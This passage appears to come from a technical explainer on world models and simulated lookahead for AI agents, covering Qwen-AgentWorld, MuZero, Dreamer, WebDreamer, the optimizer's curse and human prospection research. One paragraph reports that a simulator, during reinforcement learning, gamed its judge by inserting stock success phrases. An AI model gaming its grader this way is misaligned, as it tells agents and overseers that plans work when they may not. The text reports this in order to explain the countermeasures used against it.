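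Li and colleagues also used the trained model as a check before an irreversible step. In WebShop, checking out ends the task and the agent can't undo it, so the agents simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 33.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61 to 65 percent. GPT-4-Turbo's rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent with up to two checks, but only to 25.6 percent with up to fifty. The researchers think that repeated checks push the agent into situations unlike those the model learned from.

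### How Qwen-AgentWorld learns to simulate

Training a separate model for every environment takes a lot of work. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, released in June 2026, covers seven kinds of environment with one model: tool servers, web search, terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Its makers collected more than 10 million interaction records from their own sandboxes and virtual machines, from public recordings and from earlier agent training. Each record begins with a description of the set-up, c, followed by alternating actions and observations. The model learns to compute

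ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ)

so its prediction depends on the set-up, everything observed so far and every action including the latest. Training then has three stages:

1. In continual pre-training, an existing language model learns to continue the records word by word. It also reads specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge. Many observations merely repeat the action, so the training largely ignores those.
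2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model studies 7,094 worked examples that reason about what an action will do before predicting the result. Another model wrote three versions of each, and a judge kept the best one if it was good enough.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own predictions and receives a score for each. Most of the score comes from a language model that rates format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checks whether the prediction is right.

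In the third stage, the model learned to raise its scores by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. An agent that relied on such a simulator would be told that its plans work, whether or not they would. To counter this, the developers used the checking programs and required exact matches wherever the output has only one correct value.

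The Qwen-AgentWorld paper tests its models on AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions that a judge model compares with what really happened. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 before its world-model training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The smaller version gained more, rising from 47.73 to 56.39. Software projects were among the easiest environments, with a best score of 68.49, and search was the hardest, with a best score of 37.82. Search results depend on web content that keeps changing, which a model cannot work out by reasoning about the query.

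These scores measure resemblance, so 58.71 doesn't mean that 59 percent of the predictions were right. The judge also accepts any plausible prediction about facts that already existed in the environment, such as installed software versions or the contents of files the agent didn't create. That is sensible for a simulator used to train agents, which can practice on any believable server, but it is the wrong standard for foresight about one particular server. A prediction that nobody uses the "old-runs" directory is plausible even if someone on that server does use it. The developers found that the simulations became less faithful without a detailed description of the starting state.

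World-model training also improved the predictions an agent wrote in its reasoning. On a set of terminal tasks, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list because it did not recognize the recipient. Before training, the agent expected a new routing rule to be enough and kept adjusting the routing until time ran out. After training, it predicted that the server would reject the message before applying the routing rules, and it added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, which worked.

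### Predicting a program's output without running it

A learned model is most attractive when the real action is slow. Agents that develop machine-learning programs often wait while each version trains. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 logged runs, more than half of which had crashed. The model reads a program, the list of installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit. It then predicts the terminal output, the program's score on validation data and the type of error, if any.

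On 1,700 new programs, the trained model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9 percent of the time, against 41.1 percent for the best of the larger, prompted models. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data gave 28.0 percent, so the model had learned to do more than look up similar programs. However, the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three tasks left out of training, the model's predictions matched 53.3 percent of the time, against 42.1 percent for the best prompted model. Much of its advantage therefore depends on having logs from the task being predicted.

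The errors depend largely on what someone could tell from reading the program. MLE-World correctly predicted every failure caused by a syntax error, because the mistake is visible in the code, but it was right about only 46 percent of the programs that ran out of time.

The model also gives a confidence for each prediction, based on the probability it assigns to the most likely error type (or to no error). Predictions with higher confidence were right more often. In one setup, the agent accepts confident predictions and runs the program when confidence is low. It also runs any program that the model predicts will beat the best score so far. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 percent, and the final programs were roughly as good. The same predictions can guide a search through many candidate programs, but this raises other problems.

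The server agent could do the same, trying a command in the sandbox whenever its learned model is unsure. But it would need another rule for irreversible commands, because the model's confidence reflects how familiar the input looks. A deletion can look familiar even when the input leaves out the reporting job.

### Limits that better training won't remove

In an example from *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026), a world model wrongly predicts what a clean-up script will do because it lacks one fact. The script is meant to empty a folder inside the project, and it finds the project through a setting called GITHUB_WORKSPACE. GitHub's automated build machines normally provide this setting, and the world model assumes that it exists. On the agent's machine it doesn't, so the script empties /bin, a folder that holds essential system programs. Because both kinds of machine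 are common and the script is identical on each, more training could at best teach the model to predict that the result depends on the setting. The agent can find out what the script will do by reading the setting first, which is harmless and takes a fraction of a second.

Chance and timing also limit prediction. In another example from the paper, three processes each write one letter to the same channel, and the order depends on how the operating system schedules them. A model that predicts one order will often be wrong, even if it represents the program accurately. A single trial in a copy is not much better, because it shows only one possible outcome. Suppose compressing "old-runs" breaks another program 5 percent of the time, when both happen to open the same file at once. The probability that 20 trials all go well is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. It takes 59 trials to bring that probability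 below 5 percent.

Running time is even harder to predict. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A perfect predictor of running times could do that, so it can't exist. An agent can find out whether a program finishes within an hour by running it for an hour, but no shortcut works for all programs. Imgrund and colleagues use the example of a short script that computes the Ackermann function, which can take an enormous number of steps. A world model may give the correct result from memory but predict that the script will finish within thirty seconds. In their tests, the script was still running after an hour.

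Most everyday commands are far more predictable than this. For example, compressing twice as many files takes roughly twice as long. A timeout on the real run also limits the damage from a bad estimate, as long as it is safe to stop halfway.

Imgrund and colleagues also found that adversarial inputs can induce false predictions.

### Actions that no copy can reproduce

A copy of a system can't show consequences that happen in other people's heads or accounts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes labeling each of an agent's tools by its effect. It puts sending an email in the same class as deleting data, although sending only adds a message to the mailbox, because recipients can't unread it. A copy of the mail system can show whether the message has the right attachment, but not whether a colleague will misunderstand or forward it.

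An agent can still rehearse part of such an action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists stand-ins for several such actions. The agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, simulates a trade, or prepares a payment for someone to approve. The stand-in reveals a wrong address or amount. To predict how the recipient will react, the agent has to rely on a learned model, a language model or a person who knows the recipient.

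The table compares the three sources, with sending an email as the test case in the last row.

| | Copy of the environment | Model trained on records | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact for what the copy contains, apart from chance and timing | High for actions like those in the records | Uneven, and lower than a trained model's in the comparisons above |
| Cost | Milliseconds to seconds per snapshot, plus the action's full running time | Collecting records and training, then one quick model call | One model call |
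| Coverage | Everything inside the copy, for as long as someone runs it | Effects that appear in the records | Anything people write about, including how others may react |
| What it needs | Access to the real environment, and isolation from it | Many varied records and a description of the current state | A description of the current state |
| Good uses | Deleting files, installing software, changing settings | Frequent, similar actions that are slow to run | Early screening, and effects outside any copy |
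| Sending an email | Save a draft and check the address and attachments | Estimate the chance of a complaint, given records of similar emails | Ask how the recipient might misread it |

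## Searching simulated futures, and how errors mislead the search

A longer rollout can change which action an agent prefers. Suppose the agent has to choose between actions A and B. A gives a reward of 5 immediately and nothing later. B gives nothing immediately, but at the next step it gives a reward of 12 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4.

| Action | Pays at step 1 | Pays at step 2, on average | Total |
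|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 | 8 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent compares 5 with 0 and picks A. With two steps, it compares 5 with 8 and picks B.

B is the better choice only if it pays 12 with a probability above 0.3. If the true probability is 0.2, B is worth 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so the agent that looked further ahead has chosen the worse action, and the short-sighted agent has chosen the better one by luck. If the true probability is 0.35, an agent that believes it is 0.6 has a poor model but still chooses correctly, because both probabilities are above 0.3, so the error doesn't change the ranking.

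Real decisions have far more branches. With ten possible actions at every step, there are 100 two-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. Planning methods differ mainly in which sequences they simulate and how they estimate what happens after the last simulated step.

### Model predictive control

The simplest widely used method is model predictive control (MPC), which was already the subject of an engineering survey in 1989. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the agent simulates what would follow from each candidate action up to a fixed horizon H, scores the results, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the real result and plans again from there.

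Discarding the rest of the plan lets the agent replace a prediction with a real observation at every step. If the server agent expects a compression to free 60 GB and it frees only 40 GB, the next plan starts from the actual 40 GB.

A robot can't list every possible action, because a movement can have any direction and size. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) study robot planners that instead sample actions using the cross-entropy method. In one of their tests, the planner draws 300 random action sequences and predicts where each would end. It keeps the ten whose predicted endings are closest to a picture of the goal, then draws 300 new sequences similar to those ten. The planner repeats this for 30 rounds, evaluating 9,000 sequences in total to produce one plan.

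### MuZero

In chess or Go, a programmer can simply give the search the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero worked this way. Its successor MuZero learns a model of the game from experience, so it can also play video games whose rules nobody has written down for it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that they trained together:

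- The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no fixed meaning.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state, and returns a value estimate and a policy that gives each possible action a probability.

MuZero searches by building a tree, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current situation and moves down the tree until it reaches an action the search hasn't tried there. MuZero then runs the dynamics function once to get the new hidden state, and the prediction function once to estimate that state's value. It uses this estimate to update the average value of every action along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero favors the action the search tried most often.

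On the way down, the search takes the action with the highest value of this formula, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examine in *What model does MuZero learn?*:

Q(z, a) + c × π(a | z) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(z, a))

Here z is the hidden state, Q is the average value found so far for action a, and π is the probability the learned policy assigns to that action. N is the number of times the search has tried the action, ΣN is the sum of N over all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25 in a small search.

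Suppose the search has tried A 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and B once, with a value of 0.3. The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Under the formula, A's score is 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 4/16 = 0.72, and B's is 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.05. The next simulation tries B, because a single poor result is weak evidence. If B keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks with each try and the search goes back to A.

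During training, MuZero runs its model for five steps alongside a recorded game and corrects its predictions of rewards, values and policies. The policy learns to match the search's choices, so later searches start from better suggestions.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go without knowing the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier program, which doesn't plan. Searching during play helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the improvement was small and stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model was less accurate in Atari. MuZero also played Atari well using its policy alone, without search, so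 the policy had probably learned much of what earlier searches found.

He and colleagues tested the learned model more directly in three simple games. They replaced the policy's suggestions with equal probabilities for all actions. In two of the games, Lunar Lander and Breakout, this unguided search failed completely. The model's predictions were most accurate for actions the agent usually took and least accurate for rare ones. The policy therefore saves time and keeps the search where the model is reliable. These results understate what the complete program can do, because the researchers had removed the learned value estimates to isolate the model.

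### Dreamer

Dreamer uses simulated futures to train a policy in advance. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present the third version, which has three networks: a world model, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates values. Training repeats these steps:

1. The actor plays in the real environment, and Dreamer stores the experience.
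2. The world model learns from the stored experience to predict the next situation, the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. Starting from stored situations, the actor and the world model produce imagined rollouts of 16 steps.
4. The critic learns to estimate the total reward that follows each imagined situation, including rewards after step 16.
5. The actor learns to favor actions that led to more reward than the critic expected.

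Dreamer learns from simulated consequences during training, but the trained agent is reactive. In the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. In the two-action example, the critic would learn that the situation after B is worth 8 on average, and the actor would learn to pick B. To get a prediction of what a particular action would lead to, an evaluator has to run the world model separately.

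The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this approach background planning and notes that Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, used model predictive control (MPC). Background planning makes each decision fast, but any error in the world model can become part of the policy.

The third version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. To collect a diamond, a player needs to obtain a series of 12 items, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent the researchers trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days.

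Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds using only recorded play, although the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Because the agent never played the game during training, it couldn't discover where its model was wrong. The training therefore included a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from a frozen copy that imitated the recorded players.

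### WebDreamer and SimuRA

Web agents often can't undo a real click, so it helps to simulate clicks first. For this reason, Gu and colleagues' agent WebDreamer applies MPC to predicted pages. They tested it on replica sites and on live websites, where a search with real clicks was not feasible. The table gives success rates in percent, with different models making the predictions.

| | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
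|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.0 | 19.2 |

Dreamer-7B is the small Qwen2-VL-7B model trained further on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. On Mind2Web-Live, agents using either Qwen model without this training did slightly worse than the reactive agent, so simulation doesn't always help. But the differences there are only one to five tasks.

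Some of WebDreamer's gain could have come from comparing several clicks rather than from simulating their results. To check, Gu and colleagues had the scoring model rate the candidate clicks without predicted results. This version did only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full system.

SimuRA, another web agent, separates planning from clicking. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SimuRA*, use language models for each of these steps:

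1. An encoder summarizes the current page in words.
2. A policy proposes 20 actions in general terms, such as "explore the website", and the system merges duplicates.
3. A world model predicts a summary of the page that would follow each proposal.
4. A critic judges the progress in each predicted page 20 times, and the system averages the scores.
5. An actor turns the best proposal into a specific click or text entry.

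General actions can cover several clicks at once, so the agent needs fewer predictions to look just as far ahead. In the tests, SimuRA simulated one such action at a time. One test, FlightQA, contains 90 flight requests, each with three to eight conditions. The other used 100 questions from FanOutQA, each requiring facts from several pages.

| | FlightQA, % correct | FanOutQA, % accuracy |
|---|---|---|
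| BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source agent | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| SimuRA, taking the policy's first proposal | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| SimuRA, simulating and comparing proposals | 32.2 | 29.8 |

BrowsingAgent's score of zero on FlightQA is a weak baseline, because 93 percent of its runs ended in errors operating the browser. Comparing SimuRA with and without simulation is more informative. Adding simulation more than doubled the success rate and reduced the share of runs that ended in repeated actions from 44 to 19 percent. But the version without simulation never compared proposals, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the predictions. The FlightQA answers were also judged by a language model, which often accepted invented answers from some other agents.

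The tests mostly used GPT-4o in late 2024. On FanOutQA, SimuRA did worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, possibly because they responded differently to the same prompts. A team that upgrades the language model in such an agent should therefore retest the agent's foresight.

More recent systems apply the same idea to other actions. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent drafts calls to software tools, receives simulated results and revises its plan before making any real call. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, by Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, the agent extracts short facts from each completed attempt and uses them in later simulations. On the server, one fact might be that a monthly job reads "old-runs". This agent outperformed agents that only searched, which suggests that extra search helps most when the agent has relevant facts to base it on.

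### How errors build up

If a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 steps in a row right. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need to be right about 99.5 percent of the time at each step.

Errors in a real rollout are rarely independent. If the server agent wrongly assumes that nobody uses "old-runs", that assumption affects every later prediction. In the extreme case, every prediction depends on one assumption, so the rollout is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance of a perfect rollout is then 95 percent instead of 36 percent, but repeating the simulation won't reveal a wrong assumption.

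*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) separates errors that affect a decision from those that don't. Its experiments kept a model fixed while the planner looked one to four steps ahead. Errors in irrelevant details never mattered, while errors in relevant ones did more damage the further the planner looked. Consistent errors were worse than random ones, because random errors partly cancel when a planner averages over many simulated futures. The best learned model was trained with extra weight on key events, such as picking up an object or going through a door. This cut the error to a third, and the agent succeeded 79 percent of the time.

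Gu and colleagues found a different source of error when they let WebDreamer look two or three steps ahead instead of one. WebDreamer still beat the reactive agent, but by less. To simulate a second step, a language model has to propose another click on a predicted page. It tended to propose clicks that would complete the task, even when they weren't possible on that page. The futures that followed good and bad first clicks therefore all looked promising, which made it harder for the agent to choose between those clicks.

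### The optimizer's curse

A search can also go wrong when the model's errors are zero on average. Suppose an agent considers ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. It picks the action with the highest estimate, which on average is 1.54. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. The expected overestimate grows with the number of actions:

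| Actions compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the chosen action | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best action. The chosen action's true value is no higher than the best action's. The agent therefore overestimates the chosen action by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Its error on the best action is zero on average, so its average overestimate of the chosen action is at least zero.

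The overestimate is smaller when all the estimates contain the same error, such as a wrong figure for the size of the disk, because they rise or fall together and the ranking stays the same. It is also smaller when the actions differ widely in true value, because errors are then less likely to change which action comes first. In *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three actions worth −1, 0 and 1. The agent picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. Their original paper gave 0.22, so the overestimate persists at larger differences in value than they first thought.

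### When searching harder makes the choice worse

If all ten actions are worth 0, the agent gets less than it estimated but loses nothing by its choice. It does lose when the errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose one familiar action is worth 1 and the agent estimates it exactly. The agent also considers some unfamiliar actions, each worth 0, and its estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1.

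| Unfamiliar actions considered | Average estimate for the chosen action | Chance of choosing the familiar action | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

As the agent considers more actions, the predicted result of the one it chooses gets better, but the actual result gets worse. Researchers describe this as the planner exploiting its model's errors. It does so unintentionally, because picking the highest estimate favors actions that the model overrates. On the server, an agent that considers a hundred ways to free space is likely to choose one whose harm its model failed to predict.

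Jia and colleagues looked for this effect in simulated robot tasks. They distinguished two ways a planner can fail. In a search failure, the model would have given a working plan the best score, but the planner never tried it. In a scoring failure, the model gave a bad plan a better score than a working one. To tell the two apart, the researchers compared the score of a plan they knew would work with the scores of the plans the search had tried.

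In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, most failures were search failures (29 of 34 with a world model called DINO-WM). In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures with the same model were scoring failures. Making the search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes in PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. In Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

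A drop of two tasks could easily be chance. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, which could also be chance. A stronger result is that predicted scores in Metaworld were almost unrelated to real outcomes, with rank correlations of −0.10 and −0.02 for the two models. The scoring rule itself was sound, since it ranked a successful plan above a failed one for the same task 98 percent of the time when applied to real outcomes. With predicted outcomes, it did so only 25 percent of the time.

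In a follow-up analysis, the researchers had the model choose from recorded human or robot demonstrations and varied the number of options. More options raised success from 47 to 63 percent on the Metaworld tasks where DINO-WM ranked demonstrations best, but lowered it from 42 to 32 percent on those where it ranked them worst. They sorted the tasks by ranking quality after the fact, so the analysis is better for illustrating how ranking errors can mislead the search than for estimating how often they do.

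A better model won't fix a search failure. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the environment's true dynamics and kept the same limited search. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to separate search failures from model failures when no solution is known. Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks, and a different planner that uses only the same model and computing budget fails 25 percent. Then at least 15 points of the original failure rate come from the search, and at most 25 points come from the model and its scoring rule.

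### Shorter rollouts and replanning

Shorter rollouts give errors fewer steps to build up. When He and colleagues used MuZero's model to predict the rewards of the agent's usual behavior, its errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. WebDreamer also worked best when it simulated one step ahead. According to *pico-WAM* (2026), the 2019 method MBPO restricts model rollouts to limit this buildup of errors.

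With a short rollout, the agent misses later consequences, as it does when it picks A over B. MuZero and Dreamer reduce this problem by adding a value estimate at the end of the rollout, but the estimate only helps if training included the delayed consequences. If no past deletion on the server broke a monthly job, the estimate won't reflect that risk. Another option is to vary the horizon. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes Imagine-then-Plan, a system that chooses how far to look ahead in each situation.

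Replanning after every real step, as in model predictive control (MPC), stops old errors from carrying over into new plans. Starting from a fresh observation can help a great deal, as it did in Li and colleagues' simulated shop when the simulation began from real search results.

Replanning requires a new search at every step, which takes time. WebDreamer took two to three times as long per task as the reactive agent. An agent with a consistent error in its model may also make the same mistake each time it plans. *Not All Errors Matter* reports agents that went around in circles for this reason. Replanning also can't help if the first action is irreversible. For example, the server agent sees the reporting job fail only after the tables have been deleted.

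### Comparing several models

An engineer can train several models on different samples of the same records and compare their predictions, which tend to differ more for actions that are rare or absent in the records. PETS, a 2018 method, uses such a group of models to account for uncertainty during the search.

Averaging also reduces random errors. If five models have independent errors, averaging their predictions reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.45. In the earlier example with ten unfamiliar actions, the agent would then choose the familiar action 88 percent of the time instead of 18 percent.

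This is close to the best possible case, because models trained on similar records tend to make similar mistakes. Five models that all learned from records without a reporting job will agree that deletion is safe. Using five models also takes about five times as much computation, in training and in every search. Running one model several times takes less computation but is an even weaker test. *Second Thoughts* (2026) uses such repeated rollouts and notes that they measure how much the model's predictions vary but can't rule out a consistent bias.

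### Pessimistic planning

A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from its estimate when it is uncertain. A simple version is

score = average estimate − k × standard deviation

where k sets how cautious the agent is. In the example with ten unfamiliar actions and one model's errors, k = 2 raises the chance of choosing the familiar action from 18 to almost 99 percent. But the penalty also applies to unfamiliar actions that really are better. If the agent has only one unfamiliar action to consider and it is truly worth 2.5, the agent will choose it only 31 percent of the time.

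In the server example, a cautious choice can score only slightly below the best one. Suppose five models estimate the probability that someone still uses "old-runs" at 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 2 percent. The average is 0.5 percent, which gives deletion a score of 0.90 and compression 0.885. Using the highest estimate instead lowers deletion to 0.60 and compression to 0.84, so the agent compresses the directory. Compression scores 0.015 less than deletion if the average was right, and 0.24 more if the highest estimate was right. But if all five models had left out the possibility of another user, using the highest estimate would not have changed the agent's choice.

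Smith and Winkler recommend a related correction, which combines each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose past actions of a certain kind had an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 20 percent, so an apparent value of 1.54 becomes 0.31. If every action starts from the same average and has equally uncertain estimates, this correction makes the agent's expectations more realistic without changing its choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are less certain than others. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities, which is hardest for rare actions.

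An agent can also be pessimistic without measuring uncertainty, by staying close to behavior that it has seen work. MuZero's policy keeps its search close to such behavior, and Dreamer 4's penalty does the same in training. *Second Thoughts* adds a check after the search, in which the agent compares the new plan with repeated rollouts of its usual policy before accepting it.

### Using demonstrations to guide the search

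Jia and colleagues' own method, DemoProp, looks for recorded demonstrations that start and end in positions similar to those in the current task. It can use them for a "warm start", in which the search includes 100 demonstrations among its first 300 candidates and then continues as usual. Alternatively, it can average the 30 most similar demonstrations and carry out the result without using the world model. The table shows how many tasks each approach solved, with DINO-WM used for the warm start.

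| Environment | Main cause of failure | Tasks | Warm start | Average without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Search | 96 | 80 | 44 |
| Wall (reaching a goal through a door) | Search | 64 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld | Scoring | 168 | 100 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (a simulated kitchen) | Scoring | 90 | 77 | 88 |

Averaging fails badly in Wall because different demonstrations go through the door at different times, so their average misses the door. In Metaworld, though, ignoring the world model worked better than searching with it. Using the model to choose one of the same 30 demonstrations solved at most 87 tasks.

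The researchers also made the world model worse without changing the PushT task, by storing the model's numbers with less precision. On 96 new episodes, the warm start with DINO-WM solved 86 at full precision, 44 at 5 bits and 6 at 4 bits. The average solved 53 in all three cases because it doesn't use the model. So even on the same task, how much an agent should rely on a model depends on how accurate the model is.

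These results depend on having many relevant demonstrations. The average also requires the position where the robot's hand should end up, and without it solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. RoboCasa is a weak test, because a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90 tasks. In every setting, comparing success rates on some practice tasks would have led an engineer to the same approach as first diagnosing the cause of failure. The diagnosis is still useful for deciding what to improve, since a larger search would have helped little in Metaworld.

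## Imagined foresight in people and in written reasoning

A person who considers deleting "old-runs" pictures the disk with more free space, perhaps remembers a colleague who once complained about missing files, and decides without comparing 300 sampled action sequences. A language model that writes "nobody has touched these files for fourteen months, so deleting them should be safe" produces a similar story in text. Some errors that psychologists have found in people have close counterparts in written reasoning.

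### The simulation heuristic

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested that people answer many questions about the future by running something like a simulation in their heads. They set up the starting conditions, let the situation unfold, and judge how likely an outcome is by how easily the simulation reaches it. Because they rely on this feeling of ease, rather than counting how often each outcome occurs as a computer simulation would, anything that makes a story easier to imagine also makes it seem more likely.

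In one of their examples, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Both men expected to miss their flights and both did, yet 96 percent of students said that Mr. Tees would be more upset, since it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

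The students were making a prediction, and they may have exaggerated the difference. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, which reports four studies of regret, subway riders overestimated how much more regret they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin.

Kahneman and Tversky also looked for rules about what people find easy to imagine. Students read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a truck hit his car at a junction, and completed a sentence beginning "If only". In one version, he left work at the usual time but took an unusual route, and 33 students changed the route while 2 changed the time. In the other version, he took his usual route but left early, and 8 changed the route while 16 changed the time. Nobody in either group wrote that he would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

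When people imagine how a past event could have gone differently, they readily replace something unusual with something normal, which Kahneman and Tversky call a downhill change. They rarely make an uphill change, which introduces something unusual. Plans usually fail because something unusual happens, so someone who checks a plan by imagining it will tend to find that it works. Kahneman and Tversky offered this extension to planning as a hypothesis, since their experiment was about past events.

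Attention also affects which changes people imagine. When the story said more about the truck's driver, 68 percent of students who took the part of his relatives imagined him absent from the scene. Only 28 percent of those who took the part of Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned the driver at all. An administrator who is thinking about disk space will probably imagine changes to the disk but not to the colleague's report.

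### Building the future from memories

The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people construct these imagined scenes by recombining details from several remembered events into an event that hasn't happened yet. This is called the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. "Episodic" refers to episodic memory, which is memory for particular events in one's own life.

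Some of the evidence comes from the brain. *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults’ episodic simulation* explains that remembering and imagining rely largely on the same regions, including the hippocampus, and that damage to the medial temporal lobe impairs both. Older adults also give fewer specific details than younger adults in both tasks. But *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out that the hypothesis doesn't explain why patients with hippocampal damage also have such trouble finding their way around.

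If memory mainly supplies parts for imagining new scenes, it doesn't need to keep an exact record of old ones. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, gives this as a reason memory is so prone to distortion. If so, people also have little to draw on when they try to imagine an accident they have never seen.

### Errors of prospection

In 2007, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described four kinds of error people make when they imagine how a future event will feel. The last column of the table applies each to an administrator imagining the deletion.

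| Imagined events are | Example from research on people | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | Asked to imagine missing a train, people recall their worst experience of it | One famous data loss, or none, stands for all deletions |
| Reduced to essentials | People choose an interesting lecture in an inconvenient place if it is a year away, but a boring one nearby if it is tomorrow | Free space comes to mind, but the file names that other programs rely on don't |
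| Cut short | People imagine the first day of paralysis, before they have adapted | The picture ends before the first of the month |
| Out of context | Hungry people wrongly expect to like spaghetti for breakfast the next day | A quiet Sunday makes the directory look unused |

These results are mostly about predicting feelings, which an administrator doesn't need to do to know whether a job will fail. The second and third errors carry over most directly, because they leave things out of the imagined event itself.

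People seem to make less extreme forecasts when they know that the memory they are using is unusual. In the three studies in *The least likely of times* (2005), some participants could recall any instance of an event, and others deliberately recalled an unusual one. Both groups recalled equally unusual instances, but only the first group made extreme forecasts.

A larger improvement can come from using someone else's experience of an event instead of imagining it. Gilbert and colleagues (*The surprising power of neighborly advice*, 2009) asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, from which they could imagine the date. Others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him, from 1 to 100. The 25 students predicted their enjoyment more accurately when they had the rating.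 A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to a peer's evaluation, had the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 to 60 percent. Yet participants and independent judges expected the information about the event to be more useful.

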